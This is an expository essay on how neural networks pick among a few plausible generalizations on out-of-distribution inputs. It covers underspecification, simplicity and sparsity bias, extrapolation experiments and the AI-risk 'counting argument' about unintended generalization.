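# How neural networks choose among a few plausible generalizations on out-of-distribution inputs

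## The claim and the street-sign example

A neural network trained on examples of a task will return an answer to any input in the right format, including inputs unlike all of its training examples. How it responds to such inputs is usually called out-of-distribution generalization. Suppose a network reads street signs very well but knows no French, and someone shows it a French street sign. It may ignore the text and go by the sign's shape and colour, or it may answer as if the sign were the most similar one it learned. Either way it will sometimes be wrong, but its errors will follow a pattern that a person could learn and use to predict them. The general claim is that a proficient network follows one of a few likely rules when it meets unfamiliar inputs, rather than answering arbitrarily.

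The example works only if the text is unfamiliar to the model. Many current models can read French, so a French sign is an ordinary input for them. For those models, the sign would need to use a script or an invented language that their training data lacked.

Speech recognition has a real case similar to the imagined one. Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know* points out that a person who hears a clip in an unexpected language, such as French instead of English, will notice and say so, while speech-to-text systems transcribe it anyway. This is a general remark, not an experiment, and it is relevant only to the example's starting point, that a system may answer an input of the wrong kind without flagging it.

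### What the training data leave open

A model's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of inputs from which its training examples came. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is of a kind that this distribution did not contain or almost never produced. Some inputs are further out of distribution than others. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. A new fork of a familiar design is barely outside the training data. If a network learned from forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork differs from them in one respect, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below differs in several. French signs also vary in how unfamiliar they are. A red warning triangle with a French caption has a familiar color and shape, while a hand-painted notice with only French text gives the network few familiar cues. The network may follow different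 rules for these two signs, so the claim has to be about a particular kind of OOD input.

A *candidate generalization* is a rule that fits the training data and also gives definite answers on OOD inputs. Two examples are "go by shape and colour" and "give the answer for the nearest known sign". These can agree on every familiar sign, because the text, shape and colour of a familiar sign all point to the same answer. *Underspecification* means that several candidate generalizations fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a whole training pipeline, which is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary testing cannot separate those predictors, since it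 only uses more data of the same kind. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can match in performance on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways.

*Inductive bias* is whatever in the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) or earlier training makes a learner prefer one candidate generalization to another. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a simple example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, then receives photographs whose top-left pixel is yellow. The rule "cat or dog, whatever the pixel" fits the training data perfectly. So does a reversing rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise, but this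 rule would call every cat in the new photographs a dog. A neural network can represent either rule almost equally easily, yet nobody seriously expects a practical system to adopt the reversing one. Because both rules fit the training data, that confidence has to rest on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours by default.

Complexity alone can't explain why the reversing rule loses, because how complicated a rule is depends on the features a learner starts with. Aaronson and colleagues point out this problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1946. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are grue. "Grue" sounds contrived to us, but "green" would sound contrived to people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green thereafter) as basic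 words. The same problem applies to simplicity bias, the much-discussed tendency of networks towards functions that are short to describe or depend on few features.

The claim is that few rules are likely, which doesn't mean a person could list them just by thinking. In the street-sign example, "go by the shape" comes readily to a person, but networks may not start from the same features. cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports on a study that compared people with more than 200 networks. When the researchers filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses, people still named the animals, while most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail".

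Chance also affects which generalization a network learns. The *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so runs that differ only in seed show how much chance matters. In the experiments in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neither the initial weights nor the example order affected accuracy on the training distribution, but in extreme cases either one alone could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 per cent.

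### How much the claim rules out

Suppose the network sorts signs into 43 classes and receives 1,000 unfamiliar signs. There are 43^1000 ways to label them, a number with 1,634 digits. According to the claim, a proficient network should produce one of a handful of these labellings, apart from some errors on individual signs. If networks instead picked each label uniformly at random, two of them would agree on only about 23 of the 1,000 signs. Real networks could easily agree on more signs than that even if the number of possible rules were large.

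Researchers have defended both views in print. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) states that networks make "totally arbitrary decisions" outside the distribution of what they have learned. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reject this for networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images, and report that the answers drift in a regular way. A forum post, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, offers two guesses that are close to the two responses in the street-sign example: models may learn to ignore uninformative data, and a model facing a new mixture of familiar features may blend the closest behaviours from its training.

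D'Amour and colleagues took production-grade pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and varied choices as trivial as the seed. Networks that performed equally well on held-out data then differed on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour. They write that an underspecified pipeline will return "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from among those that fit. This counts against the idea that one training recipe always yields one generalization. But the stress tests showed how much behaviour varied between runs, not how many distinct kinds of behaviour there were, and wide divergence is compatible with a short list of rules. For example, if half the runs classify signs by shape and half by the nearest known sign, the two halves may disagree about most of the French signs even though they follow only two rules.

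### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

In short, the claim is that OOD behaviour is low-dimensional. "Low-dimensional" can mean that networks follow a few discrete rules, that their behaviour varies along a few continuous axes, or that their answers concentrate on a few outcomes. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

If there are few rules, training runs should fall into a few separate groups, with nearly the same OOD answers inside each group. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) contains a result of roughly this form. Pretrained image models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to judge whether objects are the same or different, with five seeds for each set-up. In the two set-ups that generalized best, most seeds reached high accuracy on all three OOD test sets, while one or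 two did substantially worse on all three, with a visible gap between the groups. The seeds changed only the batching of the training data. But five runs are very few, and two runs with equal accuracy may still make different mistakes.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) grouped 48 fine-tuned language models by a different criterion, whether the error rises along the straight line between two models' weights. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatically acceptable, 47 of the models fell into one group. The remaining model did better than all the others on OOD sentences. The few-rules reading would be wrong if the number of groups kept growing as researchers added runs, or if the runs formed a smooth spread with no gaps.

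A smooth spread, in which runs differ by degrees, for instance in how heavily they weigh colour against text, would also fit the few-axes reading. The most impressive numbers come from Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, seed and more. Saving each network about 70 times during training gave them 151,407 models. They treated each model's predictions as a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions and looked for a map of the points with fewer dimensions. Three axes captured 76 per cent of the "stress", a measure of how well such a map preserves the distances between models, and 50 axes captured 98 per cent.

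Mao and colleagues computed this map from predictions on the training images, where every successful run approaches the same correct labels, and many of the 151,407 models differ mainly in how far their training had progressed. The result is therefore evidence about how networks learn, and only indirectly about how they classify a French sign. A direct test would repeat the analysis on the answers that finished runs give to OOD inputs. It would then shuffle each sign's answers among the runs, which destroys any pattern linking one sign to another. The few-axes reading would fail if the leading axes captured hardly more of the variation in the real answers than in the shuffled ones.

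On the few-outcomes reading, networks give only a few different answers on out-of-distribution inputs. Kang and colleagues found, across eight datasets, that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. This constant is often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best single prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network.

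Other defaults are possible. A researcher quoted in ENSTA Paris' *The unreasonable certainty of neural networks* expects a network that knows only animals to call a car a dog with 90 per cent confidence, because dogs vary most in appearance. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and such high confidence is hard to square with the findings of Kang and colleagues, whose classifiers tended to become less confident on OOD inputs.

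"Few outcomes" is ambiguous for a classifier, because its labels could vary widely while its probabilities stayed almost constant. If 43 classes of sign are equally common in training, the optimal constant solution gives each about 2.3 per cent, so tiny differences decide which label ranks first. Refuting the reading would require showing both that labels vary as widely on OOD inputs as on familiar ones and that the probabilities show no tendency towards a constant.

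Counting shows how much the readings differ. A network that always gives the answer for the nearest known sign follows a single rule, yet it may use all 43 labels. Restricting the answers to two labels still leaves 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 signs, or about 10^301. If runs differ along one axis, and each sign switches from one answer to another at its own point on that axis, up to 1,001 different labellings are possible. That is many "rules", but a tiny fraction of the 43^1000 possible labellings. The street-sign example fits the few-rules reading best.

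### Why the claim covers only proficient networks

An untrained network's answers come from its random initial weights, so there is no reason to expect a short list of rules to describe them. A badly trained network may not follow any rule that fits even the familiar signs, and then it has no generalization to extend to new ones. A network that performs well on the training distribution can't be following a rule that fails there, and the claim is about the rules that remain.

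The restriction also excludes runs in which training went wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of language models and found that accuracy on standard tasks was generally consistent across seeds at each model size. The only two outliers were runs of the 410-million-parameter model in which the training loss had spiked. Runs like these probably went wrong in training, so counting each one as a new way of generalizing would be a mistake.

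Experimenters need to set the criterion for proficiency in advance and base it only on familiar data. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could dismiss any odd run as "not proficient" after seeing its OOD answers, and no result could count against the claim. A network that is proficient on familiar signs may still be inaccurate on French ones, since it can pick the wrong one of two plausible rules.

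### Counting generalizations with seeds

The few-rules reading suggests a fairly simple test. Train many networks that differ only in seed, and keep those that meet the proficiency criterion. Show them all the same OOD inputs. Group them by their answers, so that networks within a group agree with one another far more than with the rest. If $p_i$ is the share of runs in group $i$, compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

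The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Its exponential is the *effective number of generalizations*, which equals $k$ when $k$ rules are equally common and is lower when some of them are more common than others.

In an invented example with 100 sign-reading networks, 60 go by shape and colour, 30 give the answer for the nearest known sign, and 10 always give the most common class. The three terms of the entropy are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230. Their sum is about 0.898, and its exponential is about 2.5. The result is below three because the rarest rule contributes little. If each network had answered in its own way, the result would have been 100, the maximum for 100 runs. Because this maximum depends on the number of runs, the claim gains real support only if the result stays small as the number of runs increases.

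*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) carried out much of this procedure. It trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, varying only the seed, and measured each agent's preferences in 11 tests with two objects, using 1,000 levels per test. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Even if the other 511 had all behaved alike, this agent would have raised the effective number only from 1 to about 1.01. The effective number is useful for predicting what a network will probably do, but it barely reflects rare behaviour, which may be exactly what a safety engineer is looking for. A smaller experiment could miss such behaviour entirely. If one run in a hundred follows some rule, a batch of 100 runs has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

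Groups can also arise by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines image classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.42 per cent, among which some seeds exceeded 95 per cent. It tests whether those seeds produced better networks by splitting the test set in two and checking whether runs that did well on one half also did better than average on the other. In the same way, one can form the groups using half of the French signs and dismiss them as noise if membership doesn't predict the answers to the other half.

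The runs should also be compared at the same stage of training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found that the way language models generalize swings back and forth between checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model in training), even as the training loss gradually falls. Comparing an early checkpoint from one run with a late one from another could make a passing phase look like a separate rule. The number of rules found is also specific to the training setup. Another architecture or dataset might yield two or three rules too, but not necessarily the same ones.

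## Why training may favour a few of the functions that fit the data

Aaronson and colleagues turn Goodman's "grue" puzzle into a small learning problem. Each input consists of the time $t$ and a number $e$ that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The correct output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. "Green" corresponds to the function "return $e$", and "grue" to "return $e$ before time $T$ and $1-e$ afterwards". If all the training examples come from before $T$, both functions fit them, however many there are.

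Usually far more than two functions fit the training data. A task with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs. If the training set gives the answers for 64 of them, $2^{64}$ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit it perfectly, one for each way of answering the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing on those other inputs. Neural networks often do much better than that, so their inductive bias must be strong. Much of this bias seems to come from how a network's weights determine the function it computes.

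### From weights to functions

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly its weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the *parameter-function map*, which assigns each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with it. Many settings give the same function. If we draw parameters at random, a function that occupies a large region of parameter space will therefore come up more often than one that occupies a small region. $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing the function $f$ this way.

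A perceptron with two inputs is simple enough to work out by hand. A perceptron is a network with a single output neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. In this example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each either 0 or 1, and we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Weights | Function | Probability |
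|---|---|---|
| Both negative | always 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_1$ larger in size | $x_1$ | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative, $w_2$ larger in size | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_2$ larger in size | $x_2$ | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ negative, $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ larger in size | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1/8 |

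This perceptron can compute only six of the sixteen functions of two binary inputs, and they are not equally probable. Suppose the training data consist of one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1. Three of the six functions fit: "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$" and "$x_2$". Among the random draws that fit, these functions have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 respectively, so the effective number of generalizations is about 2.8.

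Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general result about perceptrons of this kind. Let $n$ be the number of inputs and $t$ the number of input combinations that get the answer 1. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric around zero, then

$$P(t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < 2^n.$$

In the table, for instance, $t$ is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, because once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the $2^n$ ways of choosing their signs gives a different value of $t$. But of the functions a perceptron can compute, only one has $t = 0$ and only $n$ have $t = 1$, while a great many share each value near the middle. With seven inputs, the function that always answers 0 has probability 1/128. The functions with $t = 1$ have probability 1/896 each on average, and those with $t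 = 64$ have much less, because many more functions share the same 1/128. So functions that give nearly the same answer to every input are individually far more likely. The same work proves that this tendency gets stronger as one adds layers of a standard type, at least for infinitely wide networks.

For deeper networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues borrow a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can describe an object:

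$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length of the shortest program that prints all of $f$'s outputs. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers estimate it from how much a compression method shrinks the list of outputs. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability, so ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold.

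The bound is an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function will be. It also assumes that the map favours some functions over others. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows only that any such bias will be towards simplicity. The perceptron theorem is useful partly because it proves that a bias exists. The rigorous version of the bound applies only to true Kolmogorov complexity and to sufficiently complex functions. The case for the practical version depends on how well it matches experiments.

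Valle Pérez and colleagues ran such an experiment on a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequent functions all had low complexity. The probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, where $2^{128}$ is the number of possible functions. If that pattern holds for functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

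Even so, the most common function gets only about 1.1 per cent of the probability under this law, and it takes roughly the top $10^{19}$ functions to account for half of it. An untrained network can therefore be extremely biased without concentrating most of its probability on a few functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain that the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, while the probability of each falls roughly like $2^{-K}$. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another.

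A rough calculation shows how training data can rule out most functions. Suppose the cancellation is exact, so that the functions at each level of complexity start with a combined weight of about 1, and the network has to match $m$ yes-or-no training labels. A function unrelated to the task matches all of them by chance with probability $2^{-m}$, so the chance matches at each level have a combined weight of about $2^{-m}$. The correct rule, with complexity $K^*$, keeps its full weight of $2^{-K^*}$. With $K^* = 20$ and $m = 64$, it outweighs the chance matches at any one level by a factor of $2^{44}$, or about 18 trillion.

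The same arithmetic is less encouraging for OOD inputs. Some functions match the correct rule on familiar inputs and depart from it only on unfamiliar ones, so no amount of familiar data rules them out. If a departure takes $c$ extra bits to describe, the function that contains it has $2^{-c}$ times the weight of the correct rule, so any particular elaborate departure is rare. But there may be something like $2^c$ departures of that length, and the functions that contain them could together have as much weight as the correct rule. Simplicity bias of this strength explains why a few simple rules should each turn up often, but experiments are needed to find out whether all other functions are rare in total.

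### Whether training keeps the same odds

In practice, networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. SGD could in principle strongly favour different functions from those favoured by drawing parameters at random until some setting fits the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing the two methods. In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then labelled 100 test images, for which there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings.

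They ran the training a million times and counted the labellings. They also estimated how often each labelling would come from random parameters that happened to fit the training set, using a mathematical approximation that is accurate for wide networks. For the common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the total under either method. SGD seems to mostly inherit a bias that exists before training starts. The agreement also held, though less closely in some cases, for image networks on photographs of clothing, a text network on film reviews and several variants of SGD. Settings such as the batch size made smaller but measurable differences.

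A few tens of labellings out of $10^{30}$ is weaker evidence for the few-rules claim than it sounds. The test images came from the training distribution, and the networks got about 98 per cent of them right, so most runs differed only in which one or two hard images they got wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent. The entropies of independent errors add up, so doubling the test set squares the effective number of labellings. If 100 images give an effective number of 20, then 200 similar images would give 400, and 1,000 would give about ten trillion. It makes more sense to say that these networks follow one rule and make different errors, and grouping them by overall agreement would classify them that way.

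The 2025 work tests whether simplicity bias causes good generalization. Earlier studies struggled to test this because they couldn't change the strength of the bias much. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased versions on half of the 128 possible inputs to a function of seven binary variables, then tested them on the other half. The strongly biased networks did much better when the target function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times likelier than average, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

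These networks also converged on many different functions across 1,000 random starts on the same training set, as one would expect when half of all possible inputs are missing from training. This task is perhaps closer to the OOD case than the handwritten digits are, because the training data leave so much undetermined.

This kind of preference is a *soft inductive bias*, a term the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson used in 2025. The network can still represent complicated functions but favours simpler ones among those that fit. A hard bias rules some functions out altogether, as in the two-input perceptron, where no choice of weights computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". In experiments from 2025, Mingard and colleagues compared the two kinds of bias by discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. Raising that limit beyond the complexity of the target function made little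 difference to the strongly biased network, but it steadily increased the error of a learner that gave every fitting function an equal chance. So a soft bias can provide most of the benefit of a hard limit without anyone having to know in advance how complex the target function is.

### Rules that use few features

In these experiments, a list of outputs is simple if it has a short description. Aaronson and colleagues use a narrower idea, *sparsity*, which means depending on few features. They assume that experience arrives already divided into basic features, such as what one sees and what one hears. In the emerald problem, the features are time and being an emerald. "Green" uses one and "grue" uses both, so a learner that prefers sparse rules will choose "green". This doesn't answer Goodman's objection about the choice of basic features, because the proposal assumes those features.

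Their main theorem says when a sparse rule will carry over to new conditions. Let $f$ be the correct rule and $h$ a learned rule, each depending on at most $k$ of the $n$ available features, and let $A$ be the set of features that at least one of them uses. Suppose the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the permitted rules are. (It is their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way.) Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every permitted rule $h$ that fits all the training examples agrees with $f$ on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of test inputs. This holds for any test distribution in which the features in $A$ are jointly distributed as they were in training. All the other features can change in any way at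 all.

The proof is short. Neither rule depends on anything outside $A$, so the probability that they disagree is the same in training and in testing, and standard learning theory bounds that probability in training. The term $k \log n$ appears because we don't know beforehand which features matter. Squaring the number of available features only doubles this term.

In the example of cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, "looks like a cat" can be treated as a single feature for simplicity. The ordinary rule and the correct rule both use only that feature, so the pixel is outside $A$ and can turn yellow without doing any harm. The reversing rule also uses the pixel, which puts it inside $A$. Because the pixel's distribution has changed, the guarantee no longer holds. Limiting the learner to one feature rules out the reversing rule, but a learner allowed two features can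 use it and fit the training data perfectly. The theorem gives no reason why training would avoid it. That reason has to come from a preference for the sparser of the two rules, and Aaronson and colleagues leave finding algorithms that recover the relevant features to future work.

The theorem is little help with the French street sign. If the correct answer depends on the text, then $A$ includes the text, which is what has changed. A network that relies on shape and colour uses few features but may still be wrong about the sign.

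A second version of the theorem allows an imperfect match between training and testing. It requires only that any event involving the features in $A$ that has probability at least $\epsilon$ in testing was at least $r$ times as probable in training. The learner then needs roughly $1/r$ times as many examples. When the features in $A$ take values in testing that never occurred in training, $r$ can be zero, and then no number of examples is enough.

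Counting features also depends on how one writes the input down. Whether a sign is red overall depends on thousands of pixels, so a rule based on redness isn't sparse in terms of pixels. To handle such cases, Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, functions of the form

$$f(x) = g(Wx)$$

where the matrix $W$ turns the $n$ input numbers into $k$ weighted sums. Overall redness is one such sum. A rule of this kind may draw on every pixel, provided that only the $k$ sums affect its answer. The guarantee now requires the training and test inputs to have the same distribution after one projects them onto the subspace that the learned and correct rules use between them. Changes at right angles to this subspace do no harm. The price is that the amount of data the theorem calls for can grow in proportion to $n$, where it previously grew with $\log n$. There must also be some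 limit on how wild $g$ can be. If it can oscillate freely, even $k = 1$ leaves a class of rules too flexible for the theorem to say anything.

To illustrate sparsity, Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on US census data to predict whether people in California earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 data columns the classifier used. With about 102 columns, its accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 87.5 per cent on new Californians and 86.8 per cent on Texans. With about 702 columns, the figures were 87.6 and 77.3 per cent, so a test in California alone would have slightly favoured the classifier that did much worse in Texas. More sparsity wasn't always better, as a version with eight columns reached only 81.7 per cent in Texas. The less sparse classifiers also used columns that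 differed more between the two states, which fits the theory, but the experiment didn't check the theorem's condition. It also doesn't show that neural networks prefer sparse rules without an explicit penalty, because it used a linear classifier with one.

### When ordinary tests can't choose between rules

The two census classifiers looked alike in California because California data couldn't reveal the relevant difference. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a general version of the problem. Take two processes that could have generated the data, and let $\epsilon_W$ be the typical size of the difference between them within the training range. Suppose there are $n$ observations with random noise of size $\sigma$. Then any test that uses only this data to guess which process is the real one has, for at least one of the two, a probability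 of being right of no more than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. The result covers training error, held-out error and cross-validation, the practice of repeatedly holding out different parts of the data.

For example, suppose the difference is 0.01 and the noise is 0.5. With 100 observations, the limit is about 54 per cent, barely better than a guess. It rises to 84 per cent with 10,000 observations and practically 100 per cent with a million. So the claim that in-distribution tests can't distinguish rival rules holds only when noise swamps the difference or the rules agree exactly in training. In the red pixel example the rules agree exactly, so $\epsilon_W$ is zero and more photographs of the same sort will never help. Rules that differ slightly on familiar data could in principle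 be distinguished with enough clean data, but Aguilar and colleagues report that cross-validation failed to do so in their experiments.

The simplest experiment uses the sine curve. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, a certain polynomial of degree nine stays within about 0.007 of it, but at $3\pi$, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is almost 800. A network trained on points of the sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ had an error of 0.3 per cent in that range and 155.9 per cent between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. An identical network given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, instead of $x$, had an error of 0.3 per cent in both ranges. With those inputs, points beyond $\pi$ look just like points from the training range.

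The network that received plain $x$ produced a curve that levelled off, matching neither the sine nor the polynomial. Someone who listed only those two as candidate generalizations would have missed the one the network adopted, so a short list of rules that seem natural to people may leave out the rule that training favours.

Earlier training can also supply a preference. Given data from the sine, TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued the curve to within 8.9 per cent of the sine with no special inputs. When the data came from the polynomial, its forecast still followed the sine, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial. The model strongly favours repeating continuations for curves of this shape, so its forecast was predictable in both cases but right only when the data came from the sine.

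Aguilar and colleagues make a similar comparison between $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$. The functions are equal at 1 and 2 and close in between, but at 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. Taking logarithms of the inputs and outputs turns $x^2$ into a straight line. A linear fit in those coordinates extrapolated with an error of 3.2 per cent, while a neural network in the same coordinates had an error of 83.3 per cent. The right features were not enough, because the network had no particular tendency to continue the line. They also point out that a little data from just beyond the training range can help a great deal, since that is where the candidate functions begin to differ.

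### Dimensions that never varied in training

In the sine experiment, a network has to continue further along a direction in which its training data already varied. The red pixel is a different problem because it didn't vary at all in training. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) introduced the word *hyperpolation* for estimating a function at points outside the subspace or surface on which the data lie. Suppose someone has measured the height of the ground at many points along a straight road. Estimating the height between two measured points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Estimating it in a field to the north of the road is hyperpolation. Even if the measurements show exactly how the ground rises and falls along the road, they don't show how it slopes to the north.

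Suppose a model predicts $wx + vy$, and $y$ is zero in every training example. When the model makes an error $E$, gradient descent changes $v$ in proportion to $E \times y$, which is always zero, so $v$ keeps its random starting value. Runs with different seeds therefore end with different values of $v$. They fit the training data equally well but make different predictions when $y$ is not zero.

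Suppose we now add weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Nothing in the data counteracts this for $v$, so $v$ falls towards zero in every run, and the hundred different generalizations are replaced by one that ignores $y$. If $y$ stands for features that only French text activates, this is one way a network might come to ignore the text on a French sign. But in real networks, a new feature feeds into later layers that training on familiar features has shaped, so its effect there needn't be zero or random.

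This example also shows why it's hard to say in general whether OOD behaviour should be arbitrary or predictable, since the same data and almost the same model can produce either. Ignoring the new dimension is the sparse choice in Aaronson and colleagues' sense, but something has to bias the learner towards it.

### The counting argument

In debates about AI risk, people sometimes argue that because so many functions fit the training data, a trained system will probably not do what its designers intended. The full argument has three premises.

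1. Very many functions fit the training data.
2. Most of those functions behave in unintended ways on inputs outside the training data.
3. Training is about as likely to produce any one of the fitting functions as any other.

It follows that training will probably produce a function with unintended behaviour.

There is little doubt that many functions fit the training data and that most of them are bad. In the handwritten-digit experiment, only about one in $10^{25}$ of the labellings still possible after training gets three or fewer of the 100 test images wrong. The third premise, which people who make the argument often leave unstated, is that training is equally likely to choose any of the fitting functions. This is false. If it were true, the networks in that experiment would have been right on about half of the test images, but they were right on about 98 per cent. The same argument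 would also imply that neural networks can't generalize even to new examples of a familiar kind. We can therefore conclude very little from the number of fitting functions until we know how likely training is to choose each one.

Counting parameter settings instead of functions can repair the argument, or more precisely, adding up the probability that training gives to the unintended functions. This version doesn't lead automatically to one conclusion, because simplicity bias favours the intended rule if it is the simplest one that fits the data, but works against it if a simpler rule also fits.

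The simplest fit may sometimes be wrong. In Mingard and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the function found most often by strongly biased networks was typically simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that has resisted solution for decades is suspect, because it probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. As a remedy, the paper proposes using a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If that network can solve a supposedly hard task, the dataset probably contains one. In the street-sign example, if every red sign in the training data means "stop" or "give way", a network might rely on redness when its designers wanted it to recognize particular signs.

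This reply is a better argument than the original one, but it supports a different worry. The counting argument assumes that most of the functions that fit the data are bad and that training picks among them more or less at random, so two runs could easily go wrong in unrelated ways. If the trouble is a simple but unintended rule, most runs will go wrong in the same way. Training more networks won't fix that, though it may make the fault easier to find. Changing the data so that the simple rule no longer fits might remove it. A sceptic can answer that, for complicated goals, nobody yet knows which data would make the intended behaviour the simplest fit. That may well be true, but it is a problem about choosing data, and it would remain even if the outcome of training were perfectly predictable.

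Simplicity bias is only a partial guide to which generalization a network will learn, because what counts as simple depends on the architecture and on the features the network has already learned, as TimesFM's preference for repeating curves shows. What looks simple to a person only roughly indicates what is simple for a particular network.

### Few does not mean desired

The two-input perceptron shows that a network can have only a few likely generalizations without the intended one being among them. After training on the single example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 1, it follows one of three rules. Suppose its designers wanted it to compute "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which also fits that example. This perceptron can't represent that function, so the probability that it generalizes as intended is zero, however many seeds they try.

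Conversely, networks can learn many different generalizations, if every distinct labelling counts as a separate one, and almost any of them would be acceptable. In the handwritten-digit experiment, a larger test set would have revealed an enormous number of different labellings, because each network makes its own small mistakes, but nearly all of them would have been close to the one the researchers wanted.

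## Small networks trained on data that two rules explain equally well

Researchers can't easily tell which rule a network has learned from natural photographs, because nobody has a full list of the candidate rules. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem. The experimenter picks two rules, trains the network on inputs where they give the same answer, and then tests it on inputs where they give different answers. If the network follows one of the rules throughout, its answers will match that rule on every test input and never match the other.

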